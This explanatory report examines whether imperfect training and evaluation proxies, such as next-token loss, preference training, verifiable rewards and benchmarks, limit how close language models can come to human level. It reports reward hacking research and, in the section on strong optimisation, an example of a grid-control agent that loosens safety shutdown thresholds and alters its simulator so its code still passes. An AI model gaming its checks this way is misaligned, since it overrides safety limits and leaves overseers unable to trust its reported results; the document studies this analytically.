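# Do imperfect training and evaluation measures limit how close language models can come to human-level intelligence?

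## What are language models trained and graded on, and what does each measure stand in for?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. To generate text, a program picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, after much further training. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise or lower some measured quantity that people must choose.

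Developers want a model to give correct and useful answers or, more broadly, to be generally competent. They can't measure this target directly, so they use a proxy, a quantity they can measure and expect to move with the target. Some researchers argue that relying on proxies limits how capable language models can become, while others reply that a model can match people even if its proxies are imperfect. The dispute depends on what the proxies are, and the four main ones are next-token prediction, preference training, checkable rewards and benchmarks. They can be compared on one request, in which a user supplies the design of a small bridge and writes, "explain why this bridge design is unsafe." The target here is an explanation that identifies the actual fault in terms the user can follow.

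### Next-token prediction

In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. Training then raises the probability of the token that really came next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes out the quantity that pretraining minimises. Averaged over the length of a text, it is

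$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, T is the number of tokens in the text, and x_t is the token at position t. P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability the model gave that token based on all the tokens before it. The result is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, which is the average surprise per token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it has base 2. Suppose the training text contains an inspector's report with the words "unsafe because the deck can buckle". If the model gave "buckle" a probability of one half, the surprise for that token is 1 bit. If it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the surprise is 6.6 bits.

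The measure comes from information theory. Around 1950 the field's founder, Claude Shannon, had people guess the next letter of English texts and worked out from their guesses how predictable the language is. In pretraining, a network does the guessing instead of people.

No one rates the model's output at this stage. This loss compares the model's probabilities with a token that somebody wrote for their own reasons. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from a blogger who blames the wrong girder or an engineer who identifies the right one.

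Developers use next-token loss as a stand-in for general competence. They reason that a network can't predict the ends of very many engineers' sentences without something that works like knowledge of how bridges fail. But the loss does not measure whether the model answers questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with pretraining only, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Given a request about bridges, such a model might well write another exam question instead of answering. Developers begin to fix this by training the model with the same loss formula on examples of instructions with good answers, counting the loss only on the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which became a model for many later systems, used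 about 10,000 such examples.

### Preference training

Writing a good answer to the bridge request takes an expert some time, but choosing the better of two answers is usually easier. Preference training makes use of this difference. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers collect judgements from raters, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

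Suppose the model writes two explanations. One says in two dry sentences that a diagonal brace is missing. The other is longer and friendlier, and blames the handrail. A rater picks one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers use a formula that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), a paper on learning from preferences, traces to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

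The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers answer y_1 to answer y_2, given the request x. The score of an answer is r(x, y), and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choices.

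The formula makes the strong assumption that each answer has one underlying strength and that raters' choices are noisy measurements of it. But a structural engineer and a worried householder might want quite different explanations of the same fault, and a single number per answer can't represent that difference.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model on this objective:

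$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

π is the language model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. Requests x come from a collection D, the model writes the answers y, and 𝔼 denotes the average over both. The reward model, with parameters φ, gives each answer the score r_φ(x, y). The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the log-probability π gives an answer minus the log-probability π_ref gives it, averaged over answers written by π, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Without the penalty, training can lead the model to produce kinds of text for which the reward model's scores no longer track quality,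 a failure known as over-optimisation.

The method was first developed outside language. Lambert's history begins with TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one, and treats as central the 2017 work of Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had people compare short clips of Atari play. Researchers applied the idea to language models in 2019. For InstructGPT, OpenAI gathered comparisons on 33,000 requests and ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000.

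Preference training makes two substitutions. The rater's choice stands in for the user's benefit, and the reward model's prediction stands in for the rater's choice. Casper and colleagues class one weakness of the first substitution as fundamental, meaning that developers could not fully overcome it without giving up RLHF. The weakness is that raters record approval, so a model can score higher by exploiting any difference between what people approve of and what is good. A rater with no engineering training may well prefer the friendly paragraph about the handrail. The ratings also depend on who the raters are, and Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected them for agreement with its own researchers' judgements. Some developers replace the raters with another language model, which is cheaper. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that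 the score then approximates one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

### Checkable rewards

Because a program can check a number more easily than an explanation, developers reword questions so that they have numerical answers. For example, they might ask for the largest bending moment in a 10-metre beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load of 12 kilonewtons per metre. A few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the correct one, 150 kilonewton-metres.

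*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing such problems automatically, gives the reward in one line:

$$r = V(a)$$

where a is the model's answer and V is the verifier, a program that returns 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Lambert's example from mathematics is the sum of the primes below 20, where the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. For software, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

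Lambert and colleagues coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, in their work on the open model Tülu 3. Several groups had already rewarded language models for correct answers in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI, with o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with R1, then made the practice a major stage of training.

Here a correct final answer stands in for competent work. Wang and colleagues object that the reward ignores the steps, so a model earns the same 1 for "150" whether it applies the right formula, makes two errors that cancel, or guesses. Some answers are also hard to verify automatically. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) places long proofs among the less verifiable cases, because a program can't check a new proof simply by matching it against a correct one. The bridge request has the same difficulty, because good explanations of one fault can differ in almost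 every word. Beam calculations are easier to check automatically. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested a language model on eight of them and found that results became more reliable when the model wrote code for a computer to run instead of working in prose. But a model could get every beam calculation right and still overlook the missing brace.

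### Benchmarks

Developers use the first three measures to change a model, whereas benchmarks are mainly for grading one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and both are the same for every system. University groups, companies and institutes each build their own benchmarks.

*PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models three tries at each of 189 levels based on the video game Poly Bridge. The model receives a picture of the gap, along with the permitted materials, the vehicles and a budget, and must return a complete structure of joints and members. A program first checks explicit rules, such as the maximum length of a member, the cost and whether everything connects. Legal designs then go into the game's physics simulation, and a design succeeds if every vehicle gets across within the time limit.

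With a loose budget, Qwen3-VL-Plus produced at least one design that passed the rule check on 92.1% of the levels, and a bridge that worked in the simulation on 12.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 97.9% and 81.5%. Grading on the rule check alone would have shown a gap of about six points between the two models, but the gap in the simulation was almost seventy. Zhao and colleagues also tested a stricter budget, calibrated on a bridge that a person had built for each level. Claude Sonnet 5 came first under that budget, with 50.8%.

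The rule check is a poor proxy for whether a bridge stands up in the game. The game is in turn a rough proxy for engineering, since a 12-second simulation doesn't cover corrosion or metal fatigue, and no one asked the models to explain a fault. Benchmarks usually give an exact score on specific tasks, but people want to know about something broader than those tasks.

### The proxy gap and Goodhart's law

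Wang and colleagues put the common problem into symbols. Let r*(x, y) be the true value of answer y to request x, which nobody observes directly, and let r̃(x, y) be the score that the proxy assigns. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, that the dry, correct explanation is worth 0.9 but the reward model gives it 0.6, which is 0.3 too low. The friendly, mistaken one is worth 0.2 but gets 0.8, which is 0.6 too high. Because the reward model scores the worse answer higher, training will favour it.

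The ranking matters more than the size of the gap. A proxy that scored every answer 0.3 too low would do no harm, since the best answer would still come first. Wang and colleagues therefore call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order that r* gives. This definition also works better when a proxy and the thing it stands in for are in different units. We can check whether the more probable of two sentences is also the better one, even though we can't subtract a log-probability from the worth of an explanation.

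The general worry is older than language models. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" there means what this report calls the proxy.) The American psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about schools in 1976, writing that achievement tests are informative under normal teaching but lose their value once the scores become the goal of the teaching. Both men described a tendency without specifying how much real improvement comes before the breakdown, which matters a great deal for language models.

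### Three meanings of "human level"

People who disagree about whether language models can reach human level often mean different things by "human level". One meaning is passing for a person, as in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, where a judge converses in writing and has to tell the machine from the human. Next-token prediction bears most directly on this meaning, since a model whose probabilities exactly matched human writing would explain the bridge as people do, mistakes included.

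"Human level" can also mean matching people's results. In this sense, the model finds the fault in the bridge as reliably as a competent engineer, whether or not its prose could pass for an engineer's. The unqualified term has this meaning here, always over a stated range of tasks. Checkable rewards and benchmarks are meant to stand in for this ability, but a score supports a claim of human level only if people have attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. A budget calibrated on one person's bridge does not yet provide that comparison.

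In the most demanding sense of "human level", a model would have to learn new things as flexibly as a person does, and from as little data. An engineer who has worked only in steel, for example, can read about timber, look at a few timber bridges and begin to spot their flaws. The four measures don't usually capture this ability, because they score what a model produces and not how much training material it needed. That amount can be large. Lambert describes training with checkable rewards as hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. Language models can also pick up a task from a handful of examples in the request itself, with no change to their parameters, which looks much more like the way the engineer learns. But what a model gains this way lasts only while the examples remain in its input.

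## What is the argument that imperfect measures set a ceiling, and does it follow?

The case for a ceiling starts from the proxy gap and adds several steps. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Developers can't measure the target directly, so they train and grade language models on proxies.
2. Every available proxy is imperfect. For some pairs of answers, it scores the worse one higher or gives both the same score.
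3. Training makes a model better at the target only where the proxy gives better work a higher score.
4. Above some level of ability, an imperfect proxy stops giving better work a higher score.
5. Training on an imperfect proxy therefore has a ceiling, which more data and computing power can't lift.
6. For the proxies that developers use, this ceiling lies below human level.
7. Language models trained on these proxies therefore can't reach human level.

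Hardly anyone disputes steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is roughly right, but it ignores side effects. A student who crams for an exam on steel beams will probably understand timber beams a little better too. The main problem is step 4, which doesn't follow from step 2. Suppose 5% of the entries in an answer key for beam problems are wrong, scattered at random. A model that solves every problem scores 95%, and one that solves 90% of them scores about 85.5%. The better model still scores higher, all the way up to perfect work. The result changes if the errors have a pattern. If the key leaves out the beam's own weight whenever the beam is steel, a model that repeats the omission scores higher than one that calculates correctly.

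A defender of the argument therefore has to say what kind of imperfection makes step 4 true. Researchers have offered four candidates: the training signal lacks information, raters can't reward what they don't recognise as good, strong optimisation exploits errors in the measure, and faulty tests hide how far models still are from human-level intelligence. Most people who hold these views do not claim step 6.

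### A training signal that lacks information

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, takes this view of next-token prediction. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen next in the world. He argued that the training text contains no standard of a right answer, because the model never acts and then gets feedback on whether it was right. Patel objected that text might give a model a good starting point from which it could learn by trial and error, as models already do with olympiad mathematics. Sutton granted that mathematics is different, since a model there can have the goal of finding a proof, but he didn't think this carried over to the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

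Sutton's complaint applies to human-level intelligence in its most demanding sense, learning as people do. He thinks people share most of that ability with other animals, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. But text does record some consequences. An inspector's report on which bridges buckled contains information about the bridges as well as the inspector, so how much is missing from text remains an open question.

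Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a proxy needs, though for a different kind of training. Their theorem covers objectives that score outcomes, including reward models, and not training by imitation. They ask how many bits about the designer's true goal r* a fixed proxy r̂ must carry if a very capable agent is to maximise it without catastrophe. Catastrophe means that the result falls below a threshold V†, which is no higher than the value an untrained system would achieve by blundering about harmlessly. Under their assumptions,

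$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true goal. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest. v is slightly above the average value that results when the agent maximises an objective chosen without knowledge of the true goal. Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v, and the divergence measures how different it is from a coin that lands heads with probability p.

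With invented values of V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. For an agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes to specify one outcome, and a list of millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices prove unattainable. The requirement could be trivial or hopeless, depending on how rare and how hard to reach the acceptable outcomes are, and nobody has measured that for a language model.

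The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Reward models are useful only because this is false, since a rater's verdict on one explanation of a bridge fault is good evidence of the value of similar explanations. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped and those in the same group have the same value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

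### Raters who don't recognise good work

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who had led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, made a narrower claim about preference training. They object to human "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether a proposed action is good before anyone has seen the result. They write that relying on it "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. In one of their examples, an expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a reward grounded in what happened.

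*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* (Kahn, 2026) illustrates the point with the board game Go. In the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, expert commentators were sure that AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to the program's win. If such experts had been rating moves for training, they might well have marked it down. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn from experience, with backing from the British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026).

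The claim is about superhuman ability. Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but say that imitation alone likely can't achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks. So they hold something close to steps 4 and 5, softened by "usually", but don't assert step 6. They propose using a reward from the environment, such as the one from the proof checker used to train the mathematics system AlphaProof.

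The ceiling that raters impose depends on the best work they can recognise, which may be better than anything they could produce themselves. A householder rating explanations of why a bridge is unsafe might impose a low ceiling, and a panel of structural engineers a much higher one. The argument also requires the raters to be wrong in a consistent direction. If they undervalue good but unfamiliar work only some of the time, it can still come out ahead when many ratings are averaged, just as the better model still scored higher on the answer key with scattered errors.

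### Errors that strong optimisation exploits

Optimising a proxy can turn a harmless error in it into a harmful one. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that Goodhart's law applies especially strongly to AI, because training a neural network means optimising a measure. The paper grew out of a blog post by Thomas (2019), *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, and later appeared in the journal *Patterns* under its 2020 title (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022).

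Many of the cases cited for this argument involve people as well as software. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and some left patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures recorded 90% of patients as seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were. In the United States, automatic essay graders gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words.

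Thomas and Uminsky write that "optimizing metrics results in far from optimal outcomes", by which they mean harm and waste. They don't argue that metrics cap intelligence. They accept that metrics can be useful, and recommend combining several of them with qualitative accounts and the views of the people affected. *Building less-flawed metrics*, another paper on how measurement fails, lists medicine and education among the fields that metrics have improved.

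*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when the damage has no limit. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's proxy includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. One example is a system that ranks posts online, whose value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

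Suppose revenue and engagement, the two attributes in the proxy, start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As optimisation moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the optimisation continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and diversity and well-being fall to 0. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

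The loss stops at 14.1 because no attribute in this version can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if neglected attributes can fall far enough, optimising any fixed and incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. The proof requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This requirement is met if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions hold.

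The argument also assumes that nobody revises the proxy. Suppose people can choose a new proxy at short intervals, always including the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the robot wastes no resources. Each step then brings a gain until the most important attributes matter equally. Marklund and colleagues are less hopeful about revision because they think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance, even though designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it. In one of their examples, an agent that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

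The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit beats the untrained baseline when optimised to a suitable degree, provided that the untrained policies are not all equally good. They limit optimisation with a drift penalty like the one in preference training. A developer who stops at the right point can therefore benefit from a poor proxy. But the benefit has a ceiling of a kind, because pushing a sufficiently capable agent harder on the same proxy eventually makes the outcome worse. The theorem gives no estimate of how high that ceiling is.

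### Tests that hide how far there is to go

Faulty benchmarks affect the argument differently from faulty training measures, because grading a model does not change it. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) notes that researchers most often report benchmark performance as a single metric, and that common metrics can mislead. Lopsided data are a frequent cause. If 990 of 1,000 bridge designs are safe, a program that calls every design safe is 99% accurate but misses all ten dangerous ones.

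By itself, a test like this limits only what people know about the program. It affects the program's ability when developers use the score to decide which changes to keep. A revised program that catches all ten dangerous bridges but raises 20 false alarms scores 98%, so developers who went by accuracy would reject it. They could avoid this mistake by separately counting how many dangerous bridges each version catches. Bad tests therefore support step 4 only where developers rely on them and don't notice what the tests miss.

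### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer what looks like a general proof. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of evaluation and not a bug that developers can correct, whichever training method they use. Their argument has five axioms:

1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions, such as clarity and correctness.
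2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are finite.
5. Every tool the agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the pairs of tools, because an agent can use two tools well separately and badly together.

The idea comes from economics. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift their effort away from the ones that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang present their central proposition as an instance of that result, with an AI system in the place of the employee. They assume that more effort always improves a quality, but by less and less, and that the agent behaves as if it gave each quality i this weight:

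$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here w_i is the true importance of the quality and r_i is the reward for it. The number λ, strictly between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. A quality outside the evaluation always gets the lowest weight relative to its true importance. The agent therefore spends less effort on it than the best division of effort would give it, and the work is worth less than it could be. This proof uses only the first four axioms.

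The axiom about tools supports a second proposition. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred give at least 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking grows "without bound". This goes further than their proof, because the uncovered share can't exceed 100% and the central proposition doesn't establish that the loss keeps growing with that share.

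A single score can also reflect many qualities. If an evaluator judged a whole piece of work and returned a number equal to its true value, an agent that maximised that number would divide its effort perfectly, however many qualities were involved. Wang and Huang mistakenly count any evaluator that returns one number as covering a single dimension, which would make it the worst case. An agent neglects qualities that affect the score too little or not at all, and counting dimensions doesn't show how many of those a particular reward model has. Wang and Huang do accept that effort on covered qualities can improve uncovered ones, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, and that this reduces the distortion.

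More importantly, the proposition compares two ways of using the same budget, so it doesn't set a ceiling on what the agent can achieve with a larger one. Wang and Huang conjecture that the value of the work keeps rising with capability until the agent can degrade the evaluation itself, after which it may fall.

### A shortfall without a ceiling

Suppose an agent divides its effort between the clarity of an explanation, which the evaluation covers, and the correctness of the diagnosis, which it does not. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the value of the explanation is their sum:

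$$W=\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2},\qquad e_1+e_2=B$$

In the limit of Wang and Huang's model as λ approaches 1, the agent responds only to the score, so it puts all B units into clarity and achieves a value of √B. An equal split between the two qualities is best and achieves √(2B). The table also shows the results when the value is the product of the two qualities instead of their sum.

| Units of effort | Sum, score-driven agent | Sum, best division | Product, score-driven agent | Product, best division |
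|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 8.94 | 0 | 20 |

With the sum, the agent loses 29% of the possible value at every budget because its evaluation is faulty. That is a serious loss, but the total has no ceiling. If a competent person divides 10 units perfectly, the agent matches that person with 20 units and does better with more.

With the product, the score-driven agent stays at zero whatever its budget. A product is arguably the better model of an explanation, since a clear account of the wrong fault is no use to the person who has to repair the bridge. But the result depends on the agent putting no effort into correctness. If it gives correctness a tenth of the weight it gives clarity, it puts about 0.1 of its 10 units into correctness, and the product rises from 0 to 0.99. That is about a fifth of the best possible 5, but it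 grows in proportion to the budget, so the agent reaches 5 with about 50 units. Language models bring a good deal of knowledge from pretraining to the later stages, so an effort of exactly zero is an extreme assumption.

### When "imperfect" does imply "capped"

Step 4 holds only if, above some level of ability, the proxy stops distinguishing better work from worse or starts giving worse work higher scores. Errors alone are not enough. A verifier stops distinguishing once the model solves every problem in the set, and raters stop once they can't tell which of two answers is better. The answer key that always leaves out the weight of steel beams gives worse work higher scores. In that case performance peaks and then falls, and the peak is the ceiling even for a developer who stops there.

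The ceiling follows only if nothing else in training supplies what the proxy leaves out. If pretraining, a second reward or practice on related tasks supplies it, the model can go on improving. Other qualities must also be unable to make up for the missing one. For example, if an explanation is only as good as the weaker of its clarity and its correctness, and correctness stays where pretraining left it, then extra clarity stops helping once it matches correctness. That ceiling is above zero and could be quite high. If the qualities add up instead, leaving some out of the measure produces a ceiling only if the measured ones can't improve any further, or if the agent damages the unmeasured ones as it pursues the score, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

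For the ceiling to hold, the proxy must also stay the same. If developers notice the missing quality and begin to measure it, the old limit applies only to the old proxy. A permanent ceiling would require a quality that no one can include in any proxy. The claim that such a quality exists is much stronger than the claim that every current proxy has faults.

Even when all this holds, step 6 needs separate support, because a ceiling can be above human level as well as below it. None of these proofs establishes where the ceiling is relative to what a competent person can do. Finding that out requires evidence about the specific proxy and tasks.

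## Does learning to predict human text cap a model at the level of the people who wrote it?

Next-token prediction seems the proxy most likely to cap a model at human level, since people wrote the text. In 2023, a commenter called titotal argued this using chess. Suppose developers trained a future GPT, one of OpenAI's language models, on every chess game played by people and none played by computers. To predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, the model would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would be learning to play like people, and titotal expected it to lose badly to Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any person. Another commenter had heard skilled Google engineers argue that even huge networks must stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is at that level.

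Both comments appeared under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short essay in which Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues against this intuition. The intuition amounts to step 4 of the argument for a ceiling, applied to text. Once a model is as able as the writers, it supposedly needs no further ability to reach a lower loss.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

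Yudkowsky replies that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever makes the list can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. But the product comes first on the page, so a model that has read "8,633" must factor it to predict what follows. If the primes have several hundred digits, a laptop can still multiply them at once, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

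The results section of a scientific paper is a less artificial case. To predict the numbers in it, a model would have to predict the outcome of the experiment, which the researchers may not have known until they ran it.

Suppose a laboratory loads steel beams to a fixed weight, half of them crack, and each report describes the beam and ends with "cracked" or "held". A model that can only guess, giving each outcome a probability of 50%, has an average loss of 1 bit on that last word. If a model could use the description to predict the outcome with 90% confidence, and was right nine times in ten, its average loss would be 0.47 bits. The loss keeps falling as the model's forecasts improve, even if no one at the laboratory could have made them.

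Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to people's mistakes. People make mistakes without effort, but a model has to learn enough about the writer to predict which mistake comes next. He compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without making as many mistakes herself. He adds that a person may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. He concludes from cases like these that the training task is "harder than being an actual human".

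### What a loss rewards and what a network learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning within a day, though he agreed that predicting internet text does not cap a model at human level. He argued that the behavior a loss would reward in the limit is very weak evidence of what a system with limited computing power will learn. For example, people who try to predict winning lottery numbers don't learn to do it, even though success would pay extremely well.

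Kulveit applied the same reasoning to mistakes. If a writer makes a systematic error, the most efficient way to predict it is often to copy the process that produced it, in which case the model really does reason badly while imitating that writer. If the error is random, trying to predict it would waste capacity that the network could use elsewhere. Kulveit also rejected the comparison between predicting text and being human. Brains predict sensory input, and the difficulty of that task has no upper limit either, since the input can include the readings of a particle detector.

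Paul Christiano illustrated the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games without learning anything difficult.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting only the argument that a model trained to imitate human text needs no abilities that people lack. He said he had meant only that being human is not enough to do the prediction task. In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader accused him of retreating from a bold claim to a safe one. Another defended the essay, arguing that text prediction keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. Kulveit said he had never disputed that.

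This narrower claim holds, and it refutes step 4 for next-token prediction in general, because the loss can still fall when a model knows more than the writers did. It does not establish that any real network will learn more than the writers knew, or how much a given fall in loss improves a model's abilities. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) illustrates the difference between what would lower the loss and what a model can learn. It reports tests on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, using several models trained only on historical text. The models' loss began to rise around the date their training text ended, and was higher for later events. A model that foresaw those events would have had a lower loss, but these models had no way of learning about them. Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain part of the rise.

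Christiano raised another possibility that the essay leaves open. A model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what people would write, or it might do that thinking by predicting the reasoning they would write down. For example, a model can forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or it can write out the steps a thoughtful person would take to forecast it. To the extent that the second method works better, the model relies on human reasoning, and its ability could plausibly level off near that of the people it copies. Christiano expected models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before then, so he regarded the balance between the two methods as an empirical question.

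Titotal's objection is also still partly right. Even a superhuman predictor of human chess would play like a human if we asked it for the most likely next move. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, pointed out that this can change if the training games name the winner before the moves. A good enough predictor given "White wins" might then continue with superhuman play. Titotal couldn't rule out that such a model would beat the best human player, but thought that training directly on winning would still be much more efficient.

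### Averaging out errors

A model can also outperform the people who wrote its training text without predicting anything they couldn't. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways this could happen. The simplest is that the model averages out people's errors.

Suppose three engineers judge whether a bridge is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

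$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with five such engineers the figure rises to 83.7%. But if the three engineers learned from the same faulty manual and always make the same mistakes, the majority makes them too, and its accuracy stays at 70%.

A language model trained on these verdicts learns how often each one appears. If two engineers wrote "unsafe" and one wrote "safe", its probabilities for those verdicts approach two thirds and one third. A setting called temperature controls how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program picks each token in proportion to its probability. This is equivalent to asking one of the three engineers at random, so the answers are right 70% of the time. Near temperature 0, the program almost always picks the most probable token, which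 here is the majority's verdict.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if all the sources answer the same range of questions equally often, a model that perfectly matches their combined answers can't outperform the best of them at temperature 1. They also proved that it can at a low enough temperature, provided that always choosing the most common answer would outperform the best source.

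Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using a collection of about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves and the result. It never received the players' ratings, the rules or a view of the board. To rate the models, they had each one play 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three reduced strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

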